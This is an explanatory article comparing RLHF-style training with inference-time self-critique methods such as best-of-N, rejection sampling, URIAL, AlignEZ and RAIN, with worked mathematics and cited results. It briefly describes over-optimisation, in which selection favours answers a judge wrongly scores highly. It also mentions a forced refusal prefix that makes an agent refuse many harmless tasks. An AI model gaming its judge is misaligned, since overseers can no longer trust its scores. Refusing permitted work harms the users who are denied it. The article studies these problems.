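# Aligning language models by self-critique at inference time, compared with RLHF-style training

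## What it means for a model to align itself at inference time

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers call it aligned when its answers do what people want, which usually means that they follow the request, stay truthful and avoid harm. The standard way to align a model is to train it further, after it has learned to predict text, so that good answers become more likely. The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Other methods leave the model unchanged and steer its answers at inference time, when the trained model is being used to produce an answer. In self-critique, which is one of these methods, the model assesses the answer it has written, and the assessment determines what the user sees.

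### From predicting text to answering questions

A model handles text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 200,000 of them. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives an example in which a model continuing "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. A sampling procedure picks one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

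Since a model picks each token at random, one question can yield many different answers. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For each question, the model therefore defines a distribution over whole answers, and aligning it means moving probability from bad answers to good ones.

The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities. Pretraining sets them by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues any text it is given, whether or not that text is a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in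 an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. A base model can also respond to a request with more requests, since similar prompts often follow one another on web pages. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-3 might well respond with similar requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old, according to an OpenAI researcher interviewed by Kahn (2022) in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*.

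### The three stages of RLHF

OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with the help of about 40 contractors and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Its training process became the classic RLHF pipeline.

1. Supervised finetuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
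2. Reward modelling. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's answers. The team then trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning. The language model answered 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

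Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples. Such a prompt is a simple form of inference-time steering, and it narrowed the gap between the trained and untrained models but fell well short of closing it.

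Reward modelling needs a rule that turns rankings into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ for the lead of one answer over another. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half of their comparisons. An answer whose reward is 1 higher than the other's wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 3 higher wins about 95%. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward changes no prediction, because only the difference between rewards matters.

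The reinforcement learning stage then looks for a new model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

that is, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the one that supervised finetuning produced. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take answers from the new model, ask of each how many times more probable it has become than it was at the start, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere. It grows as the new model favours answers that used to be rare, and it is infinite if the new model produces an answer that the starting model could never give. The number $\beta$ sets the price of this movement.

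According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the KL penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without the penalty, even a perfect reward would drive the model to put all its probability on the single top-scoring text.

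### The distribution that training aims for

This objective has an exact solution. Setting its derivative to zero, with the constraint that probabilities sum to one, makes the logarithm of each answer's new probability equal to the old logarithm plus $r/\beta$ plus a constant; *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the steps. Hence

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

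The best possible model under this objective is the starting model with each answer reweighted by its reward.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The starting model gives the harmful answer, which has a reward of 0, with probability 0.2, and the harmless answer, which has a reward of 1, with probability 0.8. Let $\beta$ be 0.5. The harmful answer's weight stays at $0.2 \times e^0 = 0.2$, while the harmless answer's weight rises to $0.8 \times e^2 \approx 5.91$. Dividing by the total of 6.11 gives the harmful answer a probability of about 3%.

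The optimum tolerates some harm because of the penalty for moving away from the reference. A model that always gave the harmless answer would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.11, for a net 0.89. The optimum earns 0.97 with a penalty of 0.06, for a net of about 0.91. A smaller $\beta$ would lower the harmful share, to about one in 90,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. But even as $\beta$ approaches zero, the distribution gathers on the best answers "among those supported by the reference", in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), so an answer that starts with probability zero still has probability zero at the optimum, whatever its reward.

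Two variants of RLHF share this goal. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, rather than people, supplies the preference labels. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. It then fits those probabilities to preference pairs without a separate reward model.

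### Reaching the same distribution with frozen weights

Sampling from $\pi^*$ doesn't require training. The formula defines $\pi^*$ as a reweighting of the starting model's distribution, and statisticians have long had ways to sample from reweighted distributions. The simplest is rejection sampling. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to language models to produce better training data, but the sampler itself needs only the starting model and a reward. It draws an answer and keeps it with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward available. Otherwise, it discards the answer and draws again.

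In the example, the sampler always keeps a harmless answer and keeps a harmful one with probability $e^{-2}$, about 0.135. Out of 1,000 draws, it keeps all of the about 800 harmless answers and about 27 of the about 200 harmful ones. Harmful answers are then 27 of 827, or 3.3%, exactly the share that ideal training would have reached. The method changes no weights and takes about 1.2 draws per answer.

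This is why inference-time alignment is possible in principle. Korbak and colleagues describe finetuning and sampling as two ways of approximating one target. Finetuning searches for new weights whose ordinary output resembles the target, while sampling keeps the old weights and simulates the target from their output. In practice, PPO does not reach the exact optimum, and sampling is rarely exact because $r_{\max}$ is usually unknown and the number of draws is limited. One practical compromise is to draw a fixed number of answers and pick one at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. *Q-Probe* (2024) proves that, as the number of draws grows, this procedure approaches the same optimum.

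Best-of-N is cruder and more common. It draws N answers independently from the frozen model (a model whose weights nobody changes while the method runs) and returns the one that the judge scores highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_N \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \hat{r}(x, y_i).$$

The judge is whatever supplies the score $\hat{r}$. In the two-answer example, best-of-N fails only if every draw is harmful, which happens 4% of the time with two draws and 0.8% with three. Here N replaces $\beta$ in setting how strongly the method optimises for the score. Liu and colleagues warn that best-of-N relies too heavily on its judge, and a large N can favour answers that the judge wrongly scores highly, a failure known as over-optimisation.

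The equivalence holds only when both methods use the same starting model and the same reward. RLHF normally starts from a model that has already been trained to imitate thousands of human demonstrations, so sampling from a raw base model aims at a different target even with the same judge. The two methods can also require very different amounts of computation. If only one answer in a thousand were harmless and the judge accepted nothing else, rejection sampling would need about a thousand draws per answer. The sampler also reproduces the judge's errors. If the judge in the example misclassified 40% of harmful answers as harmless, the harmful share of the output would rise from 3% to about 11%.

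### Who judges, and whether the weights change

Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target from the method of reaching it, and either can go wrong without the other. The same separation is useful for sorting alignment methods by whether they change the model's weights and whether the judge is the model itself or something outside it.

| | External judge | The model as its own judge |
|---|---|---|
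| Weights changed | RLHF; DPO on human preferences; RLAIF with a different model as labeller | RLAIF in which the model labels its own answers; Constitutional AI, which trains a model on its own critiques and revisions |
| Weights frozen | Best-of-N with a reward model; a reward model that guides each token | Best-of-N by self-evaluation; search with rewinding; critique and revision |

Self-critique at inference time occupies the lower right cell. *SDA* (2025), a paper on steering open models without finetuning, draws a related distinction between inference-time methods that add outside components and those that rely on the model's own capacity to improve its output. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they act before the model starts writing, while it writes, or after it has finished. Some methods that act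 before writing have no judge. URIAL, for instance, is a fixed prompt with three worked examples, and Pan and colleagues credit it with performance comparable to finetuning.

The survey also explains the appeal of frozen-weight methods. They need no training run and often no labelled data, they leave the knowledge from pretraining intact, and they let a user change the objective without retraining. Many also work on commercial models whose weights the user cannot access. Methods that intervene while the model is writing are less likely to work on these models, because they often need access to the model's internals.

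### Three claims about self-critique

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest statement of the strong claim that self-critique can replace training. In their method, a frozen model rewinds and rewrites text that it has judged harmful, and they conclude that a model's capacity for alignment is "entirely self-contained". Their argument relies on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which style of response to use. If alignment only selects among responses the model can already produce, they reason, it should not require new weights. Rejection sampling supports that step, because it selects among a model's outputs without changing its weights. But "self-contained" needs qualifying, since a person still writes the prompt that asks the model whether an answer is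 harmful, and human preferences enter through that prompt instead of through thousands of labels.

A weaker claim is that self-critique can improve a model that has already had RLHF-style training. Li and colleagues offer evidence for this too, reporting a gain in truthfulness on LLaMA-2-chat, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. Someone who accepts the weaker claim would keep the training pipeline and use extra computation at inference time.

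The sceptical claim is that self-critique only draws on what training or pretraining supplied. By the mathematics above, this is true of any method that reweights a model's existing answers. It also applies to RLHF, at least as OpenAI first described it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. So the objection does not by itself favour training. It is stronger when applied to the model's ability to judge its answers. If a frozen model recognises harmful answers because an earlier round of RLHF taught it to, then its self-critique depends on human feedback, and its success is not evidence that the feedback was unnecessary.

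A test of the strong claim therefore has to start from a base model, and few models in everyday use are base models. Lambert describes current post-training as a sequence of supervised finetuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports extensive post-training and notes that crowd workers help improve the company's models by selecting preferred answers. It also lists text generated by other models among the training data. A base model trained on such a mixture may have learned part of its judgement from models that people had already aligned, which makes a clean test harder to run now than it was with GPT-3.

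## What the frozen model must already be able to do

A method that selects among a frozen model's answers can return only answers that the model sometimes gives. The number of samples it needs depends on coverage, the probability that the frozen model gives a good answer. A handful is enough when coverage is high, but the number becomes impractical when coverage is very low.

### How many draws it takes

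Let $\gamma$ be the probability that a single draw gives a good answer to a particular prompt. If the draws are independent, the chance that all $N$ of them are bad is $(1-\gamma)^N$. Because $1-\gamma \le e^{-\gamma}$, that chance is at most $e^{-\gamma N}$. To keep it below some tolerance $\epsilon$, it suffices to draw

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

answers. For a 99% chance of at least one good answer, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the logarithm is about 4.61. Ten draws are then enough if half of the model's answers are good. If one in a hundred is good, it takes 461 draws, and if one in ten thousand is, about 46,000. The formula is a little generous when good answers are common (seven draws would do in the first case) and almost exact when they are rare. Extra certainty is cheap: going from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number of draws. Low coverage is expensive, since a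 tenfold drop in $\gamma$ means ten times as many.

An average success rate can hide this. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.5 for half of the prompts and 0.001 for the rest, so that a single draw succeeds about 25% of the time overall. If $\gamma$ were 0.25 on every prompt, 19 draws per prompt would be enough for a 99% success rate. The mixed prompts require about 3,900 draws each, nearly all of which are needed only for the hard half. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures coverage by averaging $1/\gamma$ over prompts, which gives the expected number of draws needed to see an optimal answer, about 500 in this example.

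Coverage comes from pretraining. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed when the judge is accurate. They also show that learning to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage as a by-product, provided the training text contains good answers. But the average quality of a model's next-token predictions, the usual measure of pretraining, can be a poor guide to coverage. In their graph-reasoning experiment, this measure kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. A better way to choose a base model for selection is to sample many answers to typical prompts and count the good ones.

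Reinforcement learning depends on coverage too. When the reward is simply right or wrong, the model learns nothing from a batch with no right answers. Training can also destroy the coverage it relies on. Huang and colleagues construct a worst case in which the base model needs at most six draws on average to give an optimal answer. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO descends, drives the probability of that answer close to zero while the average reward is still rising, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty that ties the model to its starting point does not prevent this, but periodically moving that reference point to the latest version of the model does. Because the case is constructed, it does not show how often this happens in real training runs. It cannot happen with best-of-N, which always draws from the same frozen model.

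### Where the judge's knowledge comes from

With enough draws, the candidates are likely to include a good answer, but a selector still has to pick it out. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a selector can learn to do this from examples alone. In their setting, every answer is either acceptable or not, and the true standard of acceptability belongs to a known class of standards. The selector is given prompts, each with several answers from the model and labels that mark the acceptable ones. It must then choose an acceptable answer from a fresh batch.

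Whether selection can succeed depends on a property of the class of standards that Hanneke and colleagues call its alignment dimension. Given $d$ pairs of answers, each pair attached to a prompt, there are $2^d$ ways to name a winner in every pair. Suppose that for each of these ways, the class contains a standard that accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. If the winners are then named at random, knowing the result in some pairs gives no information about the others. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which such a set of pairs exists. They prove that selection is learnable, with finitely many labelled examples and finitely many draws, if and only if this dimension is finite.

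The proof that a finite dimension is necessary assumes that half of the model's answers are good, so coverage is excellent, with ten draws almost always including a good answer. Selection still fails if the dimension is infinite, because there are always enough independent pairs that a new batch will probably consist entirely of answers from pairs the selector has never seen. The selector can then only guess. However many labels it has had, there is some standard under which it has at least a 2 in 7 chance of choosing wrongly on at least an eighth of new prompts.

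When the dimension is finite, a tournament works. The selector learns to tell the good answer from the bad one in a pair, compares every pair of candidates, and returns the answer with the most wins. If it judges every mixed pair correctly, each good answer beats all the bad ones, so no bad answer can have the most wins. Fitting an accept-or-reject rule to the labels and then running best-of-N on it can fail even when comparing candidates would succeed.

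In this theory, a judge's information about acceptable answers can come from labels or from prior limits on what could count as acceptable. One of the paper's examples needs no labels because, for any given prompt, the same answer is acceptable under every standard in the class. A model that judges itself receives no new labels at inference time, so its information about good answers must come from pretraining, any later training, or the prompt that describes what to look for. The theorem applies only to yes-or-no rewards and assumes that the true standard is in the class. Experiments are needed to measure how accurately real models judge their own answers.

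### The superficial alignment hypothesis and URIAL

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that alignment teaches a model little beyond style, which implies that coverage is already good for ordinary conversation. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, citing as evidence LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model that they finetuned on only 1,000 examples and that was still competitive with far more heavily trained assistants. This evidence is indirect, because a small training set might still teach a model something new.

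Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had an aligned model answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the same text so far, and checked where it ranked the token that the aligned model had chosen. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Most facts in the answers appeared at positions where the two models agreed. The disagreements were mostly in words of style, such as "Thank", "Here" and "Remember", and in words of caution or refusal, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". They became less common as an answer went on. The results were much the same when Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had supervised finetuning but no RLHF, were compared with their own base models.

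This is good evidence that the base model can continue an answer in the assistant's manner, but weaker evidence that it would produce one on its own, because at every position it was continuing text that the aligned model had written. The differences also add up over a whole answer. At these rates, 200 tokens include about 45 that the base model did not rank first, of which about 16 were outside its top three.

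If base and aligned models differ mostly in style, a prompt might supply that style. Lin and colleagues built URIAL on this idea. Its fixed 1,011-token prompt gives general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three worked examples. The sample answers begin by engaging with the question, list their points where a list suits, and end with a summary. One responds to a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money. It offers sympathy, practical advice and a clear statement of the ethical problem.

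GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, safety and four other qualities. Llama-2-70B averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for the version that Meta had trained with RLHF. URIAL raised Llama-2-70B's safety score from 1.50 to 4.96. Mistral-7B with URIAL also beat its finetuned version, by 4.63 to 4.44, but the weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, below its finetuned version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training, and they expected that coding, mathematics and interactive agents would still need it.

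Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) responded to the URIAL work in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They tested the method on more base models using MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up out of 10.

| Model | First answer: URIAL / tuned | Follow-up: URIAL / tuned | Average: URIAL / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
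| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

On the two models from the original study, URIAL scores nearly as well as tuning. On the two stronger models it trails by more than two points, mostly because it does worse on the follow-up question. Part of that weakness comes from the prompt, whose examples all stop after one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each example, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well short of the tuned model's 7.73. Adding more examples also helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30.

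They also found that the prompt contributed less than previously thought. Lin's team had always chosen the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, and neither the base models nor the tuned ones resemble those in use today. The lasting result is the pattern in the table, where a prompt matched early, light post-training but fell behind as post-training improved.

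### Measuring what is already there

Part of the trouble with the hypothesis is that nobody had defined "superficial". Critics such as Lambert took it to imply that a little finetuning should be enough to reach a model's best performance, and pointed out that on many tasks performance keeps rising with more finetuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) instead measures a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a pretrained model, it needs to contain only what the model lacks, which may be a prompt, some training examples or a set of weight changes. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many hard tasks have short programs once a pretrained model is available.

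A short program can greatly raise a base model's score, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability. The base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The best scores required much longer programs. The smaller Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its highest score on GSM8K and 25 million on a test of following instructions. Prompts such as URIAL made the shortest programs but brought only modest gains, while the higher scores came from programs that finetuned the model or added weights to it. After full post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. This may be partly because the developers had included training data for both tests in the post-training.

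These lengths are upper bounds, since there may be a shorter program that nobody has found. They also leave out running time. A very short program could draw a million answers to each question, so selection could have low complexity and still take too much computation to be practical.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as what it can produce with a finite amount of sampling and search. The limit matters because a language model gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability, so asking whether it could ever produce a behaviour is not much use. Training counts as elicitation if it makes accessible behaviour more reliable, and as creation if it makes new behaviour accessible. Knowing the training method is not enough to tell which has happened, because reinforcement learning may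 only amplify rare successes, and supervised finetuning on a stronger model's answers may teach something new.

They describe four situations, which fit the draw counts above. Behaviour in a "basin" turns up in ordinary sampling. Behaviour in a "tail" turns up only over hundreds or thousands of draws, and a judge that can recognise it may produce a large gain without adding anything new to the model. Behaviour behind a "barrier" requires a long run of unlikely steps, and unsupported behaviour is behaviour to which the model assigns no probability.

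Selecting among finished answers becomes impractical when the model rarely produces a good one. If a task has 20 steps and half of the model's continuations at each step are good, a complete answer is good about once in a million draws, and a 99% chance of finding one takes about 4.8 million draws. If a reliable judge could check each step before the model went on, 16 draws per step would be enough, or 320 in all. This is the argument for searching while the answer is being written, but it depends on a judge that can assess unfinished work.

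Li and Liu propose a criterion but report no experiments testing it on any particular model. Their question is still the right one to ask of a claim that training created an ability: could the base model already do it with a larger sampling budget? The same question matters for self-critique, because if a frozen model cannot produce good answers even with a large budget, having it critique them will not help unless the critique changes how it generates the next attempt.

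### When a few tokens decide the answer

The token-shift results don't show that training does little, because changing a few tokens can change the whole answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they started its answers with a refusal phrase and let it continue, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, with "I apologize, but I cannot" the most effective. The base model could already continue a refusal once it was given the first few tokens.

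A frozen model can refuse well enough when its answer is made to start with "I can't", but something has to recognise which requests call for a refusal. In the 2025 paper *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, starting every answer of a Llama-3.1-8B agent with that phrase made it refuse all the harmful tasks in one benchmark, but also far too many harmless tasks in others.

The same is true in mathematics, on a larger scale. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They had the base model write solutions to AIME 2024, a mathematics competition test, and used a token from the trained model only where the two models' predictions clearly diverged. Replacing an average of 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to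 over 25%, matching the trained model. Conversely, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions erased the entire gain.

The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time where the two models diverged. That supports the view that this kind of training mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applies Lin's token-shift method to reasoning models, likewise finds that reinforcement learning changes the base model's predictions much less than supervised finetuning does.

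This does not show that the frozen model could have done the job alone. In the Qwen experiment, the trained model decided both where to step in and what to write. Even with only three candidates at each of 38 positions, there are more than $10^{18}$ combinations, and a solver without the trained model would have to find a good one using its own judgement. Training can therefore change very little of the text and still contribute what matters most, the ability to choose well.

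### AlignEZ: steering from the inside

*Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) presents AlignEZ, which draws on what a frozen model has already learned by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Selection and prompting, by contrast, work with the text itself. The base model first describes how a helpful and a harmful assistant would behave, then answers a set of questions in each role. AlignEZ compares the activations behind the two sets of answers and uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to find the main directions in which they differ. When a user asks a question, it pushes the activations towards the helpful directions or away from the harmful ones. Unlike best-of-N, this changes the distribution that answers come from, so it can raise coverage itself. The method needs no weight updates or human labels, but it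 does require access to the model's internals.

The gains from AlignEZ are real but small. Adila and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the edited model's answers with those of the unedited base model, and subtracted losses from wins. The result was positive in 87.5% of the combinations of model and task, and averaged 7.2 percentage points. Two earlier steering methods that used human preference data had positive results in 75% and 56.3% of cases. AlignEZ also helped a model that had been trained with DPO on 1% of the available preference data, bringing it level with a model trained with DPO on 25%.

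Beating an untuned base model is a low bar for a method that might replace training. An earlier version of the work, *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*, found that AlignEZ closed an average of 31.6% of the gap between base and tuned models.

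## How accurately a model judges its own answers

Selecting a good answer depends on having good candidates and a judge, and in self-critique the frozen model is the judge. The simplest way to obtain a self-evaluation, the score a model gives its own answer, is to show the model the answer and ask a multiple-choice question about it.

### Asking the model for a verdict

RAIN prompts the model to decide whether the assistant's response is harmful, judging the conversation only on its content. The prompt then gives the generated text, followed by two options, one calling the response harmless (scored +1) and the other calling it harmful (scored −1).

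A model may favour option A or option B regardless of its content. Li and colleagues therefore ask the model twice, swapping the two descriptions between the labels, and average the scores. A model that always picks A gets +1 once and −1 once, so its bias averages out to zero instead of producing a wrong judgement. The swap does not correct for a model that favours the word "harmless" or judges harm poorly.

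Human preferences enter through the wording of the question, because someone chose to ask about harm rather than, for example, honesty. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, the goal was a favourable film review, which is unrelated to safety.

### How accurate the verdicts were

Li and colleagues measured how accurately models judged their own answers on HH, an Anthropic dataset of sensitive questions that can draw harmful answers. The columns give model size in billions of parameters.

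| | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 52% | 60% | 81% | 84% | – |
| LLaMA-2 | 52% | 61% | – | – | 98% |

The two smallest models judged their answers only slightly better than chance. A verdict counted as correct when it matched GPT-4's, so these figures measure agreement with a stronger model, not with people. To check GPT-4's judgments, ten human raters also assessed answers from LLaMA-2 13B. They rated 89.5% of LLaMA-2 13B's ordinary answers harmless, while GPT-4 rated 91.1% harmless. The similar totals are reassuring, but the raters and GPT-4 could still have disagreed about which answers were harmful.

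An accuracy of 81% also means less than it seems to. GPT-4 classified 82% of LLaMA 30B's ordinary answers as harmless. On that mix, a judge that called every answer harmless would be right 82% of the time without filtering out any harmful ones.

### What filtering can achieve

How much a judge helps depends on its errors in each direction. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are harmless, $t$ the rate at which the judge accepts harmless answers, and $f$ the rate at which it accepts harmful ones. Accepted harmless answers then make up $pt$ of everything the model writes, and accepted harmful ones make up $(1-p)f$. Among accepted answers, the harmless share is

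$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is harmless by $t/f$. With a yes-or-no judge, drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't make the answers that pass any safer, because $t/f$ doesn't depend on the number of draws.

Of 1,000 answers from LLaMA 30B, 822 are harmless. A judge that is 81% accurate on both harmless and harmful answers would accept about 666 harmless answers and 34 harmful ones, raising the harmless share from 82% to 95%. Of 1,000 answers from LLaMA 7B, 644 are harmless. A judge with 52% accuracy would accept about 335 harmless answers and 171 harmful ones, raising the harmless share only from 64% to 66%.

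Li and colleagues ran a comparable experiment in which the model generated 500 answers to each question and selected the one it rated best. The table compares their results with the formula's predictions and the results of RAIN's search.

| Model | One answer | Formula | Own pick from 500 | RAIN search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 66.2% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
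| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 95.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

The formula predicts almost no gain from filtering for the 7B models, and they gained almost nothing. For LLaMA 30B, it predicts a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was about 6.

One possible reason is that the judge's errors were lopsided. On LLaMA 30B's mix of answers, a judge that accepts 95% of harmless answers and 84% of harmful ones is 81% accurate overall, but only 84% of the answers it accepts are harmless. A judge that accepts 78% of harmless answers and 5% of harmful ones is also 81% accurate, but 99% of the answers it accepts are harmless. For safety, the rate at which a judge accepts harmful answers therefore matters much more than its overall accuracy.

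The shortfall could also arise if the harmful answers were concentrated on a few questions. The formula pools all the answers, whereas a selector has to return one for every question. If the model is harmless 99% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest, the average is still 82.2%. But applying the formula to each group separately gives 88.4% after filtering, close to what Li and colleagues found. This example doesn't establish that their data were distributed this way.

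Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the same relationship on problems with known answers. Their "verifier gain" is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct, which is the formula above minus $p$. They paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as judges and let each solver try again until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten times. Verifier gain predicted the improvement from retrying well, and better as the number of attempts grew. Someone considering self-critique can therefore estimate its benefit from a single round of judging on labelled answers.

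### Why a search can beat the formula

RAIN's search did better than the formula predicts in all three rows. The formula's assumptions don't hold for a search. It assumes that the judge sees each finished answer once and that the model keeps producing the same mixture of answers, whereas a search scores unfinished text and steers the model towards openings that score well, which raises $p$.

The search also averages many verdicts. The value of an opening such as "Robbing is" is the mean score of the continuations tried so far, perhaps "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense". If the verdicts' errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts that are each 81% accurate is right 95% of the time. Averaging helps a weak judge much less. If each verdict is 52% accurate, a majority of five is right 54% of the time, and even a majority of 101 is right only about 66% of the time.

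The assumption that repeated verdicts are independent is hard to meet. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models from Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 family judge each of their own answers to mathematics problems 64 times. The larger models nearly always repeated their first verdict, right or wrong, so asking them again would add little. Verdicts are more likely to vary when they concern different continuations or come from different judges. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) takes the majority verdict of three open models on whether an answer is harmful and reports about 94% agreement with human labels, though this is no longer self-evaluation.

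### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues give a general definition of what a model gains by judging its own output. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of the answers from a model $\pi$, and let $\hat{u}(x,y)$ be the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A function $w$ turns each score into a weight, and the weights define a new distribution over answers:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, w(\hat{u}(x,y)).$$

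The generation-verification gap is $J(\pi_w) - J(\pi)$. If $w$ is 1 for scores above some threshold and 0 for the rest, $\pi_w$ is the filtered output. If $w$ is $\exp(\hat{u}/\beta)$, $\pi_w$ is the target distribution of RLHF, with the model's own score in place of the reward. The gap therefore applies to training on self-evaluations as well as to filtering with them.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. They divide the gain on each prompt by the difference between the model's average quality and the best possible quality, then average over prompts. If every question were alike, the formula would predict a gap of 13 points out of a possible 17.8 for LLaMA 30B, or a relative gap of 73%.

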